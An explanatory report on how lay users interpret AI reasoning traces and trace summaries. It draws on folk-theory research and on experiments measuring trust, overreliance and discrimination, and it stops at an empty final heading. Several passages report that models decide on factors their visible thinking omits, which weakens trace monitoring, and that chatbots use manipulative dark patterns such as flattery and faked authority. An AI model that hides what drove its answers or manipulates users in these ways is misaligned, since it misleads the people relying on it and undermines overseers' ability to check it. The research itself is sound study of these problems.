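# How Lay Misconceptions of Reasoning Traces Shape Trust and Oversight of AI

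## What is a reasoning trace, and how is trust in it measured?

A reasoning trace is text that an AI language model writes before it gives its answer. Language models are programs that generate text piece by piece, and those trained to write a trace first are called reasoning models. Many chatbots display the trace, or a shortened version of it, next to the answer, often under a heading such as "Thinking". Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax bill or a rash may therefore also see several paragraphs that look like the working behind the answer.

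People interpret reasoning traces using their existing ideas about how computers and chatbots work, some of which are wrong. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments on how people understand traces and whether they accept more wrong answers after seeing one. The practical question is whether a trace helps ordinary users notice the AI's mistakes or makes those mistakes easier to believe.

### How a model produces a trace

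A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes each new token from the user's question and everything it has written so far. A model that answers at once has no written intermediate results to work from. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, such a model must get the answer right the first time and cannot change its approach halfway.

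The trace supplies the scratch work. Anthropic uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both exactly. Euclid's method for this is to divide the larger number by the smaller, keep the remainder, and repeat with the smaller number and the remainder until nothing is left over:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the answer is 21

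Once the model has written "147", that number is part of the text it uses to compute the next line, so it does not have to do the whole calculation in one step. A failed attempt also stays in the text, and the model can then try something different.

Developers teach models to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 reasoning models learned in this way to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. Where the score depends on the final answer, this training favours text that leads to right answers, but does not directly favour text that accurately describes the computation to a reader. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites earlier research in which traces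 did not need to mean anything to a reader in order to produce correct answers.

Traces vary widely in length. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. In Google's *Gemini thinking*, a sample response to a puzzle about which of three people lives in which of three houses contains 297 tokens of thinking and 171 of answer. Customers pay for the thinking whether or not they see it. Anthropic warns that the billed token count will not match the visible one, so the length of the displayed text is a poor guide to how much the model wrote.

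### Raw traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations

The reasoning a chatbot shows may be the raw trace, a summary of it, or an explanation that a model wrote afterwards. The divisor question shows how much these can differ.

A raw trace is the intermediate text without any editing. For the divisor question it might run like this (the example is invented):

> 1071 and 462. Both divide by 3: 357 and 154. 7 as well? 7 × 51 = 357, 7 × 22 = 154. So at least 21. Is that everything? Safer to do Euclid. 1071 − 924 = 147. 462 − 441 = 31, no, 21. 147 = 7 × 21. Remainder zero. OK, 21.

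A trace summary is a shortened, rewritten version that the user sees in place of the raw text. Anthropic's sample summary for this question names Euclid's method, gives the three lines of division and states the result. If a model wrote a summary like that from the raw trace above, it would leave out the first approach, the arithmetic slip and the moment of doubt, which are perhaps the parts a careful reader would most want to see. At Anthropic, a different model from the one that answers the question writes the summary, and the answering model never receives it.

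Summaries can also add their own tone. OpenAI publishes a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" It is a first-person paragraph about how well known the fact is and about perhaps adding "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is famous. The answer itself is one plain sentence. The summary gives readers the impression of someone weighing how to reply, whatever the raw tokens contained.

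A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after the answer exists. For the divisor question, it could be "The answer is 21, because 1071 = 21 × 51 and 462 = 21 × 22, and 51 and 22 have no common factor." This proof is correct and tidier than the trace, but it doesn't show how the model found 21. A different model can also write the explanation. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations. Half of the answers were wrong, and V3 wrote arguments for those too.

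Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which a trace reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Faithfulness is separate from correctness. The proof above is correct but would still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and a faithful trace can record reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

Some products now also display text that doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. When a model works through a long task with tools like a search engine or a code editor, it may write short progress notes between steps, which can look much like a trace on screen. In Anthropic's sample, the model writes that it has confirmed the cause of a software bug and is about to edit a particular file. OpenAI calls a similar category commentary. Palod and colleagues point out that the commentary in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models is distinct from the intermediate tokens, and they suspect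 that the models may write it after the fact.

### What the products show in late 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the raw text of their models' reasoning traces. Developers who build on these models can get a summary at most, and with the current models they usually have to request it.

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are more open. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, thinking is on by default, and the chain of thought (another name for the trace) is returned in a separate field from the answer. In an older guide, DeepSeek invited users to "view, display, and distill" this text. To distil a model is to train another model on its output. OpenAI lists protection against distillation as a reason for discarding stored reasoning when a customer switches between model families. Moonshot AI returned reasoning in a separate field with an early preview model, announced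 in *Kimi 长思考模型 API 正式发布* (2025). The company says its later model, Kimi K3, always reasons. NVIDIA, which offers K3 on its own platform, instructs developers to send the reasoning content back to the model with each earlier message, so developers evidently receive it.

| Provider | Reasoning text that developers can get | What they get if they change no settings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary | None |
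| Google (Gemini 2.5 and 3 series) | Summary | None |
| Anthropic | Summary | None on newer models; a summary on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier, when thinking is on |
| DeepSeek | Chain of thought | Chain of thought |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K3) | Reasoning content | Reasoning content, as part of the model's message |

These settings are for developers. Chat users see whatever the app's designers decided to display. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* describes a "Thinking" indicator with a timer that runs in the Claude app while the model works. An expandable section then appears above the answer, and the user has to click it to read the summary. Occasionally the text breaks off with a message that the rest is not available, because the company's safety systems have flagged something in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains how to choose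 a thinking level, from Instant up to Pro, but does not describe how the reasoning appears on screen or what it represents.

When the companies describe the text, they mostly present it as showing how the model reached its answer. Anthropic tells app users that its thinking section is "valuable for verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion". Google tells developers that the summaries let them see how Gemini "broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion". Neither company says there that the text may omit something that drove the answer. OpenAI doesn't say so either where it introduces its summaries, nor does DeepSeek in its guide to thinking mode.

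Anthropic gave that warning elsewhere, in its announcement introducing visible thinking in Claude. It wrote that models very often make decisions based on factors they do not discuss in their thinking, so monitoring that thinking could not support a strong safety argument. The displayed text was fuller then. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, whereas the Claude 4 models return summaries. The current help page thus recommends using a summary for verification but omits the caution Anthropic gave about visible thinking in general. Users could get the idea that the display records how the answer was produced from the help page itself.

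### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Such an idea is a folk theory, an informal and often partial account that people use to explain how a technical system works and to decide how to act towards it. For example, someone may believe that a chatbot is more careful when it "thinks" for longer, and so skip checking its slow answers. Folk theories can be right, or right enough to be useful, but this report focuses on those that lead people to accept answers they should have questioned.

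To find out whether that happens, researchers can measure trust, which is an attitude: how far a person believes the system can be depended on. They usually measure it by asking for a rating. Reliance is a behaviour, namely whether the person accepts or follows the system's answer. Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. A hurried employee may paste in a chatbot's answer without trusting it much, and someone who rates the chatbot highly may still check everything it says. Palod and colleagues collected data on both by asking participants to judge whether each answer was correct and, separately, to rate their trust.

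Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, or following the AI when one's own information is better. When trust or reliance rises, overreliance may rise, fall or stay the same. Palod and colleagues explain why this used to matter less. The older field of explainable AI dealt mainly with specialised systems that were reliable but opaque, and it aimed to get people to trust them. More trust in a reliable system is usually a gain. Language models, by contrast, produce fluent explanations but are not guaranteed to be right.

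Measuring only trust or reliance can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an AI answers ten questions, six correctly and four incorrectly. A user who sees only the answers accepts five of the correct ones and three of the incorrect ones. If shown a trace with each answer, the same user accepts all ten, including the four incorrect ones.

| | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
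| Right answers accepted | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Answers accepted in all | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Answers judged correctly | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Discrimination | 8 points | 0 points |

Reliance has risen from eight answers to all ten, and a trust rating would probably have risen too. A company could report in good faith that users found the version with traces more trustworthy. Yet the user still judges only six answers in ten correctly, because they accept one more right answer and one more wrong one. Since they now accept every answer, they no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

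The last row of the table captures this. Discrimination is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones:

discrimination = (right answers accepted ÷ all right answers) − (wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers)

A perfect judge scores 100 points. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero, and someone who accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones scores below zero. A score of eight points from a single user on ten questions would mean very little, since changing one decision about a wrong answer moves the score by 25 points. Experiments therefore pool the judgments of many participants.

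Researchers also use other measures, which can give a different picture of the same data. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of wrong answers among those a user judged to be correct. In the invented example, it barely changes, rising from three in eight (38%) to four in ten (40%). Excessive caution can also lower it. A user who accepted one right answer and rejected the other nine, five of which were right, would have a false trust of zero. Palod and colleagues therefore also report how many right answers people accepted and how many judgments were accurate overall.

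Overall accuracy also has a weakness, because it depends on how often the AI is right. If an AI is right 95 times in 100, a user who accepts everything judges 95% of the answers correctly with no discrimination at all. This problem disappears when right and wrong answers are equally common, because accuracy and discrimination then rise and fall together, and 60% accuracy always corresponds to 20 points of discrimination. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones because, with a near-perfect AI, even people who check nothing would seem to do well. But the AI in such an experiment errs far more often than most users would tolerate, so the number of mistakes participants accept can't be used to estimate how many mistakes people accept at home.

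They also chose exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that participants were unlikely to be able to solve. Participants who could work out the answer would not need the explanation, so the experimenters could not tell what it had contributed. This choice isolates the effect of the displayed text, but it leaves out much of what people can do in ordinary life. Everyday oversight is the checking that ordinary users do, or fail to do, when they use AI for their own purposes. It includes reading the trace for errors, redoing a sum, opening a source, and asking somebody who knows.

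## What do people believe about how algorithms and chatbots work?

Where people look for mistakes in an AI's answer depends on how they think the system works. Someone who believes that a chatbot copies its answers from an encyclopedia may wonder whether the entry is out of date, but probably won't consider that the answer might not come from an entry at all.

In the mid-2010s, well before chatbots became popular, researchers studied folk theories of this kind by asking people about the algorithms that choose posts for Facebook and Twitter feeds. Some of their findings have turned up again with chatbots.

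### Folk theories of social media feeds

On Facebook's News Feed, an algorithm chooses which of their friends' posts users see. To find out whether users knew this, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They recruited people to roughly match the US population on gender, age, race and socioeconomic status, although 21 of the 40 worked or studied at the local university.

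The researchers first asked participants to imagine that a friend had posted a public story and to say whether it would appear in their own Facebook feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered anything. They assumed that they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

Participants then used FeedVis, a tool the researchers had built, which listed everything their friends had posted next to the posts Facebook had displayed. Eleven of those who hadn't known about the filter learned they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven had assumed that these friends never posted. One woman had never seen a post from a certain friend and had concluded that the two of them weren't close.

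Using Facebook was not enough to teach people about the filter. Those who knew about it had not been members for noticeably longer and did not have more friends on the site. But they visited about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others, and all of them had tried to adjust the feed's settings. It is hard to tell from 40 interviews whether adjusting the settings helped people discover the filter or whether they did so because they already knew about it.

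Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email, and 21 of them said they had started trying to control what they saw. Some now "liked" fewer posts because they thought each like would affect their feed, while others liked more to keep seeing a friend's posts. Most were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, but six were less satisfied, and the woman who had misjudged her friendship stopped using Facebook.

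Eslami and colleagues described the theories themselves in a second paper on 40 users, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016). According to Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”*, they found ten, including that the feed favoured friends the user interacted with, posts that were popular overall, or plain text over photos. Some participants thought the selection was random, and others saw Facebook as all-seeing and impossible to understand. When asked to plan how they would change their feeds, participants used only two of the ten theories: that interacting with a friend brings up more of that friend's posts, and that settings such as "hide" affect the feed. Eight people could not think of any way to change their feeds. A theory can thus explain the feed to someone without suggesting how to change it.

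Rader and Gray (2015) got a very different result on awareness. Of the 464 Facebook users they surveyed, 75% did not think they were seeing every post by their friends, and only 8% thought they were. Some of the gap may be due to wording, because they asked directly whether the feed showed everything, which could make a person suspect that it doesn't, while the question about Sarah gave no such hint.

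Bucher (2016), in *The algorithmic imaginary*, studied people who had already noticed the algorithm. She searched Twitter for personal remarks about it between October 2014 and June 2015, contacted 47 of the people who made them, and interviewed the 25 who agreed by email. Many had changed how they posted to fit their theories of the algorithm. Michael, a musician, told Bucher he had no clue what the actual algorithm was, but he believed that a post sinks unless it attracts attention within about ten minutes, so he chose the night and the wording with care. Nora, a student, posted late on weekday evenings and kept other people out of her profile pictures.

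Bucher uses the term "algorithmic imaginary" for how people imagine and experience algorithms and what this leads them to do. She insists that it does not mean a false belief. Facebook's algorithm learns from user behaviour, so when thousands of people click and post according to their theories of how it works, they change the data it learns from. This could make a theory that was wrong at first slightly more accurate.

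The largest of these early studies examined reactions to a false rumour. In February 2016, BuzzFeed reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one arranged by an algorithm, and users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. In *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) collected 102,827 English-language tweets with the hashtag. They and their assistants classified about 10,000 by hand and trained software to classify the rest.

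In the hand-classified set, 2,321 tweets (23%) expressed some theory of the algorithm. More than two-thirds of those theories were abstract claims that the algorithm would do something bad to the timeline, be the opposite of a timeline, or turn Twitter into Facebook. The remaining 31% were what DeVito and colleagues call operational theories, which include some basis for choosing tweets. These users expected the algorithm to favour popular tweets, tweets that served Twitter's own interests, or tweets it rated as relevant to them.

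People with operational theories tended to make more specific complaints, such as that they would lose live coverage of sports. Most of the vague anger came from people with vague theories. DeVito and colleagues suggest that knowing more about algorithms may help people object in ways a company can act on. However, their data cover only tweets from five days of protest, and their definition of a theory was broad enough to include opinions about an algorithm's consequences, such as the tweet that gave the paper its title.

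### What the public thinks a chatbot does

Chatbot users can hardly overlook that they are dealing with a machine, or at least with something that answers in text. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, weighting the answers to represent the country. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the published data and found that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Far fewer knew how. When the survey asked what the AI is actually doing when it responds, people chose as follows:

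- looking up the exact answer in a database: 45%
- guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned: 28%
- following a script of prewritten responses: 21%
- passing on an answer that a human in the background writes: 6%

Mishra counts the second answer as correct. Regular users did no better than anyone else, with 27% choosing it and 44% choosing the database. As with the Facebook filter, seeing the output does not seem to teach people how it was produced.

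Regular users did better on a question about how AI learns to write. Overall, 39% said it read huge amounts of text, which is roughly right. Another 33% thought programmers had written rules for it, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. The last two ideas suggest that a person has at some point approved what the chatbot writes.

The survey also asked about "hallucinations", the usual term for false statements that a language model makes up. 51% of respondents understood the term, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but the question may partly have tested vocabulary, since someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant may not know the word for it.

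Mishra also suspects that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database trust those answers too much, because they assume the facts in the database have been verified. That's plausible, but the survey figures don't test it. The experiments that come closest to testing it appear later in this report.

Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 to name the first type of AI that came to mind (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Of these, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or something from science fiction, and only 3% search engines. So Americans rarely think of search engines as the typical AI, even if many believe that a chatbot works much like one. In another American survey, presented in *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), 49% of people who use language models said the models were smarter than them, which few people would say of a database.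 Because these were separate surveys, they can't show how many people believe both that a chatbot works like a search engine and that it is smarter than them, but studies that let users talk at more length suggest that such mixed views are common.

### How users explain chatbots in their own words

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups in which ordinary people discussed how chatbots work. Participants formed theories by guessing at the meaning of terms like "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own chats, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. These theories dealt with where a chatbot gets its knowledge, what it is like and what to expect of it, and they influenced how people used it.

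People sometimes confuse generating text with searching for it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites interface research by Brachman and colleagues (2025) on this confusion. A search engine finds a page that already exists. The page may be wrong, but the reader can see who wrote it and when. A language model composes new text that may not match any existing page, and even the titles and authors it cites may be made up. Many chatbots can now also run a search and add the results to the text the model is working from, but the answer reads much the same as one written without a search.

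Lin also cites a study by Jones and colleagues (2025) in which users misunderstood what a chatbot with memory stores and reuses. Lin then cites experiments in which human-like cues in the interface changed how accurate or risky people thought the system was, and nationally representative research that found people increasingly see AI as human-like.

How human-like people think a chatbot is can affect how they interpret its mistakes. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Rapp and colleagues on nonsensical chatbot replies. People with a background in computer science, or a lot of practice with language models, saw such replies as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced them of its own accord and found them uncanny.

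People also disagree about who is responsible for a chatbot's behaviour. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied "dark patterns", their term for manipulative or deceptive ways a chatbot can steer its users. They gave 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily noticed replies that faked authority, invaded their privacy or seemed to be selling something, but they often missed flattery and long-windedness or accepted them as normal chatbot behaviour.

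When Shi and colleagues asked who was responsible, some participants blamed the company and its developers, some blamed the model itself and some blamed users. Many said the blame was shared or unclear. It makes sense to blame the developers if the chatbot is a product, and the model if it is more like an agent. People who blame both apparently combine these two views, and they can ordinarily use a chatbot without having to choose between them.

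### Six misconceptions and Lin's corrections

Lin tries to classify such errors and lists six misconceptions, two of which are pairs of opposite errors. He argues that a slogan like "glorified autocomplete" is usually based on something true about language models and becomes a folk theory when people mistake that one feature for the whole system.

| Misconception | What is true in it | Lin's correction |
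|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete, or "stochastic parrots" that string words together without meaning | Their basic training consists of predicting the next token | Judge the whole product, including its tools and settings |
| They produce the average of the internet | They learn which continuations are likely across a huge body of text | They learn a wide range of continuations; bland answers usually result from product choices |
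| They just memorise their training data | They do reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns; check whether a given passage is a copy |
| They remember everything about me, or they remember nothing | Chatting does not change the model itself, but the product may store information separately | Ask where this product keeps information and how it reuses it |
| Fine-tuning is a removable safety filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the same internal numbers that hold the model's knowledge, so treat it as real training |
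| They think like humans, or they understand nothing at all | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Describe which tasks they do reliably; don't take fluent writing as a sign of beliefs or desires |

The first correction matters most for judging what a chatbot can do. Lin's example is GeneGPT, a system that gives a language model access to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Although the model inside GeneGPT was still predicting tokens, "it only predicts the next word" would have been a poor guide to how well the system would perform.

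Lin distinguishes three kinds of chatbot memory that users tend to confuse. The first is what the model learned in training, which doesn't change while people chat with it. The second is the current conversation, which the model can use only as long as it fits into the text the model can process at once. The third is the logs, profiles or documents that the company may keep and partly feed back into later conversations. A user who tells a chatbot about an illness may therefore be right that the model learned nothing from it but still be wrong to think the information is gone.

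The fifth misconception concerns fine-tuning, which is additional training after the main run, often guided by people's ratings of answers. Lin's example is DeepSeek R1, which avoids certain political topics. DeepSeek's app has filters that interrupt or overwrite some replies, but part of the censorship is in the model itself, so removing the filters would not uncover a neutral model.

Lin's article is a conceptual essay with no original data. Its worked examples come from the AI policies of scientific publishers and psychology associations, so the list better reflects errors that circulate among educated professionals than what most users think. Someone who believes that a chatbot follows a script, for instance, is unlikely to think of the removable filter.

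These misconceptions overlap somewhat with the answers to the public survey. The 45% who chose the database gave an answer close to the third misconception, which Lin also describes as treating the model as a giant lookup table. Mishra counts guessing the next words as the correct answer, but it is the first misconception if a person takes it for the full story. The database answer is also partly right for a chatbot that searches the web before it answers.

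### How researchers find out what people believe

Few people have a complete theory of how chatbots work, so the method used to study their beliefs can influence what researchers find. In *The Algorithm and the User*, a panel of researchers in this field said both their methods and the interpretation of the results were still open to debate.

Interviews produce the most detail, especially when participants have something like FeedVis in front of them. But some of Eslami's participants had just learned that the algorithm existed, and may well have come up with their theories on the spot. Focus groups have a related problem, because participants can adopt one another's explanations.

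Studying spontaneous remarks avoids prompting people for theories, but most people don't volunteer one. About 77% of the hand-classified #RIPTwitter messages contained no theory, and it's unclear whether their writers had none or just didn't tweet it. Bucher's method could find only people who had noticed the algorithm and cared enough to write about it.

A multiple-choice survey can cover a whole country, but respondents have to choose from explanations written in advance. In Mishra's figures, the four answers about how a chatbot responds add up to 100%, so people who had no idea aren't counted separately. Someone choosing at random would be right 25% of the time, so the 28% who chose the correct answer may include many lucky guesses. Respondents who think a chatbot looks things up and then puts them into its own words also can't express that by ticking one box.

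French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, tried to combine the freedom of an interview with the size of a survey. They collected metaphors for the Facebook News Feed and Twitter from 3,375 people. With a second group of 1,547 people, they grouped the metaphors into a smaller number of folk theories using factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds items that tend to go together. They then repeated the analysis with another 1,597 people. Participants didn't need any technical vocabulary, but the researchers still had to decide what belief a cluster of metaphors expressed.

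Scenarios are good for comparing reactions, but they can make a problem easier to spot than it would be in real life. Shi's participants saw the manipulative reply together with a neutral one, whereas a user at home sees only one reply. If people missed flattery even with a neutral reply for comparison, they probably miss more of it in their own chats.

Chat logs record people's behaviour but not the beliefs behind it. Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages that 36 students exchanged with ChatGPT over more than a year. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week, ahead of any kind of completed task. The researchers connect this with older findings that people apply social rules to computers without deciding to. A student could respond this way and still sincerely tell an interviewer that ChatGPT only predicts words.

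### When is a false theory a misconception?

A false theory can still be useful. In a 1986 study of home heating that Quartz describes, Willett Kempton found that some people think of a thermostat as a valve that releases more heat the further they turn it. Others think of it, more accurately, as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a set temperature. Yet in some cases the people with the valve theory operated their thermostats more effectively and even used less energy.

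Something similar could be true of chatbots. Someone who believes a chatbot looks everything up might stick to well-documented subjects and ask for the source each time. These are good habits, but they rest on a mistaken belief, which gives the person no reason to suspect that the chatbot may invent the source. Lin mentions the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, which exposed citations of legal cases that an AI had fabricated. It would be odd for a database to hold a case that never took place, though it might hold one with an error in it.

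Some false theories are clearly harmful. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on Facebook users who blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures actually filled the feed because they were popular with other users.

Experts also hold folk theories. For Lin, "folk" describes a way of explaining things, and the same researcher may use a technical account at work and a slogan in conversation. One of his examples comes from a scientific society, the Association for Psychological Science, whose policy warned that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this treats skill with language as ruling out scientific accuracy, regardless of the system's tools or checks.

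Sometimes nobody outside the company can tell whether a theory is false. Facebook did not publish how its feed worked, so researchers could record the ten theories but not reliably judge which were correct. Theories about chatbots are easier to check in one respect, because the basic training method is public. But with a closed product, as Lin notes, outsiders can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from a filter around it.

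Lin counts a claim as a misconception if it both blurs a distinction that matters, such as the one between a model and the product built on it, and invites a mistaken conclusion about the system in question. The second condition is more useful for everyday oversight because it concerns what a person does with the belief. The belief that "it looks the answer up" is harmful for a lawyer who files a citation without opening it, but makes little difference for one who opens every citation anyway.

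## What do people take a displayed trace to be?

When a chatbot displays a trace, users see text that appears to describe what happens between their question and the answer, so they no longer have to imagine it. They might read this text as a record of the model's thoughts, a worked solution they can check, a sign of effort or care, or a glimpse of a mind. One person can hold several of these views at once.

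Researchers have rarely asked users directly what they think a trace is. They have mostly given people some reasoning text and asked how far they trusted it, how clear it was or how it made them feel. Even the open-ended questions tend to suggest an answer. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked participants how seeing the AI's "thinking process" had affected them, and *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) asked how people felt while the chatbot was "thinking". Someone who replies in the same words may believe that the chatbot thinks, or may just be repeating the question. The evidence is therefore mostly remarks people made while answering a different question, and changes in their ratings and choices.

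### A record of thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual names for a displayed trace, such as "reasoning trace" and "thinking trace", imply that the text resembles the steps a person would take and lets users see how the model thinks. They consider this dangerous because it confuses people about what the models are and how to use them. They are mainly criticizing other AI researchers' vocabulary, so their argument isn't evidence of how many users draw that conclusion.

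Two of Cox's participants apparently took a chatbot's displayed thoughts for an account of how it had arrived at its advice. One wrote, "I appreciated seeing the chatbot's thought process in formulating the answer". Another said the thoughts had "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". But Cox and colleagues had produced the thoughts by telling GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write a sentence or two about the chatbot's values and intentions. They used the same prompt for the advice itself whether or not a participant saw any thinking.

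Researchers can also make a text look more like live thought than it was. For *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), the researchers had the long raw reasoning of Google's Gemini rewritten as a short first-person narrative meant to sound "as if you are figuring things out in the moment".

A study of how readable traces are offers some indirect evidence. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, recruited 100 people and gave each of them five questions about how events related in time, together with the answers and one kind of reasoning text. A quarter of the participants read raw traces by DeepSeek R1. The others read summaries of those traces, post-hoc explanations, or short traces that an algorithm had built by picking out the relevant facts. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller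 OpenAI model, wrote the summaries and explanations. Participants rated the texts on five-point scales:

| | Raw R1 traces | Summaries | Post-hoc explanations | Algorithm-built traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Reasoning fits the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

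The paper calls these figures medians, although values like 4.55 look more like averages. R1's traces ranked last on every question about interpretability, with an overall score of 3.39, slightly above the middle of the scale. People therefore seem to have found them exhausting but not incomprehensible.

One of the questions was whether the reasoning helped readers understand why the model had reached its conclusion. The algorithm-built traces scored highest, at 4.86, and the post-hoc explanations scored 4.29. R1's traces scored lowest, although they were the only one of the four kinds of text that a model had written while working out the answer. Each participant saw only one kind of text and could not tell where it came from. Still, the ratings suggest that readers judge how well a text explains a model's decision by how easy it is to follow.

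Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small language models on each kind of text. R1's traces produced the most accurate version of three of the four models, while the algorithm-built traces that readers liked best were among the least useful for training. A later paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), recommends that developers separate the text that trains a model from the text they show to users. It also reports that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems, and that incorrect traces did not necessarily make answers worse. Large commercial chatbots may behave differently from these small models. But if their traces are also only loosely linked to their answers, a user who finds no mistake in the steps has learned less about whether the answer is correct than they might think.

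### A worked solution to check

Many people say they use the reasoning to check the steps. The most detailed account comes from Sun and colleagues, who ran an online experiment with 68 English-speaking adults. Each participant entered six yes-or-no factual questions and received a prepared answer to each, with a step-by-step rationale. Three of the six rationales contained a deliberate factual or logical flaw. Some rationales also ended with a sentence expressing confidence ("I am confident in my reasoning") or doubt. Participants then accepted or rejected each answer and rated their confidence and trust.

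| | Certain cue | No cue | Uncertain cue | Correct rationale | Flawed rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 96% | 91% | 84% | 94% | 86% |
| Confidence in own decision (out of 7) | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.31 | 5.77 | 5.47 |
| Trust in the information (out of 5) | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| Trust in the AI system (out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.76 | 3.55 | 3.87 | 3.64 |

Sun and colleagues also varied how the rationale appeared. 23 people saw it with the answer, 22 saw it after a short delay, and 23 had to click a button labelled "Show/Hide thinking steps" to see it. The groups accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers, respectively. The format had no significant effect on any measure, but with so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

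In their written comments, participants said they used the rationale to decide how far to trust the answer. Some looked for considerations the AI had missed, or for context it might be hiding. Several wanted separate steps so they could find where an answer went wrong, and some liked to see the AI correct itself. But participants also turned to the rationale when they knew little about the topic. One said that "it helped me feel more confident" then, which sounds more like reassurance than checking.

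Participants' decisions only partly resembled a careful audit. Acceptance fell by 8 percentage points when the rationale was flawed, so some of them presumably noticed the flaws. But acceptance differed by 12 points between rationales with a confident closing sentence and those with a doubtful one, even though that sentence contained nothing anyone could check. Sun and colleagues also asked whether each rationale seemed correct but don't report the replies, so it's unclear how many people spotted the flaws.

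It also matters whether the answers were right. In the example Sun and colleagues published, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the AI correctly answers no in both versions. The flawed rationale places Miami in California but still leads to the correct answer because it also places the city on the Atlantic. A participant who accepted this answer despite the geographical error made the right decision.

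If the other questions followed the same pattern, as the description of the materials suggests, participants saw no wrong answers. The experiment then can't measure overreliance or discrimination between correct and wrong answers. The lower acceptance rate with flawed rationales would be a loss, because people rejected more correct answers. One participant described the dilemma: "the final answer seemed more right, while reasoning said something else". Sun and colleagues also write that incorrect rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale, but every group in their experiment saw a rationale.

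Smaller studies suggest that checking a trace is hard work. *ReTrace* (2025), which tested a tool that turns traces into interactive diagrams, found that people with the raw text searched it for an answer and then verified that answer, which they found demanding. One participant said that only the diagram let them see "the logic behind the steps". *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) tested a tool that lets users edit a model's reasoning. In interviews, most participants said they would want to double-check the reasoning if they were asking for advice for themselves. Yet one of them had only skimmed the ordinary reasoning text during the study, and another thought that reading so much of it would not always be practical. People may therefore not use traces the way they say they would.

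### A sign of effort or care

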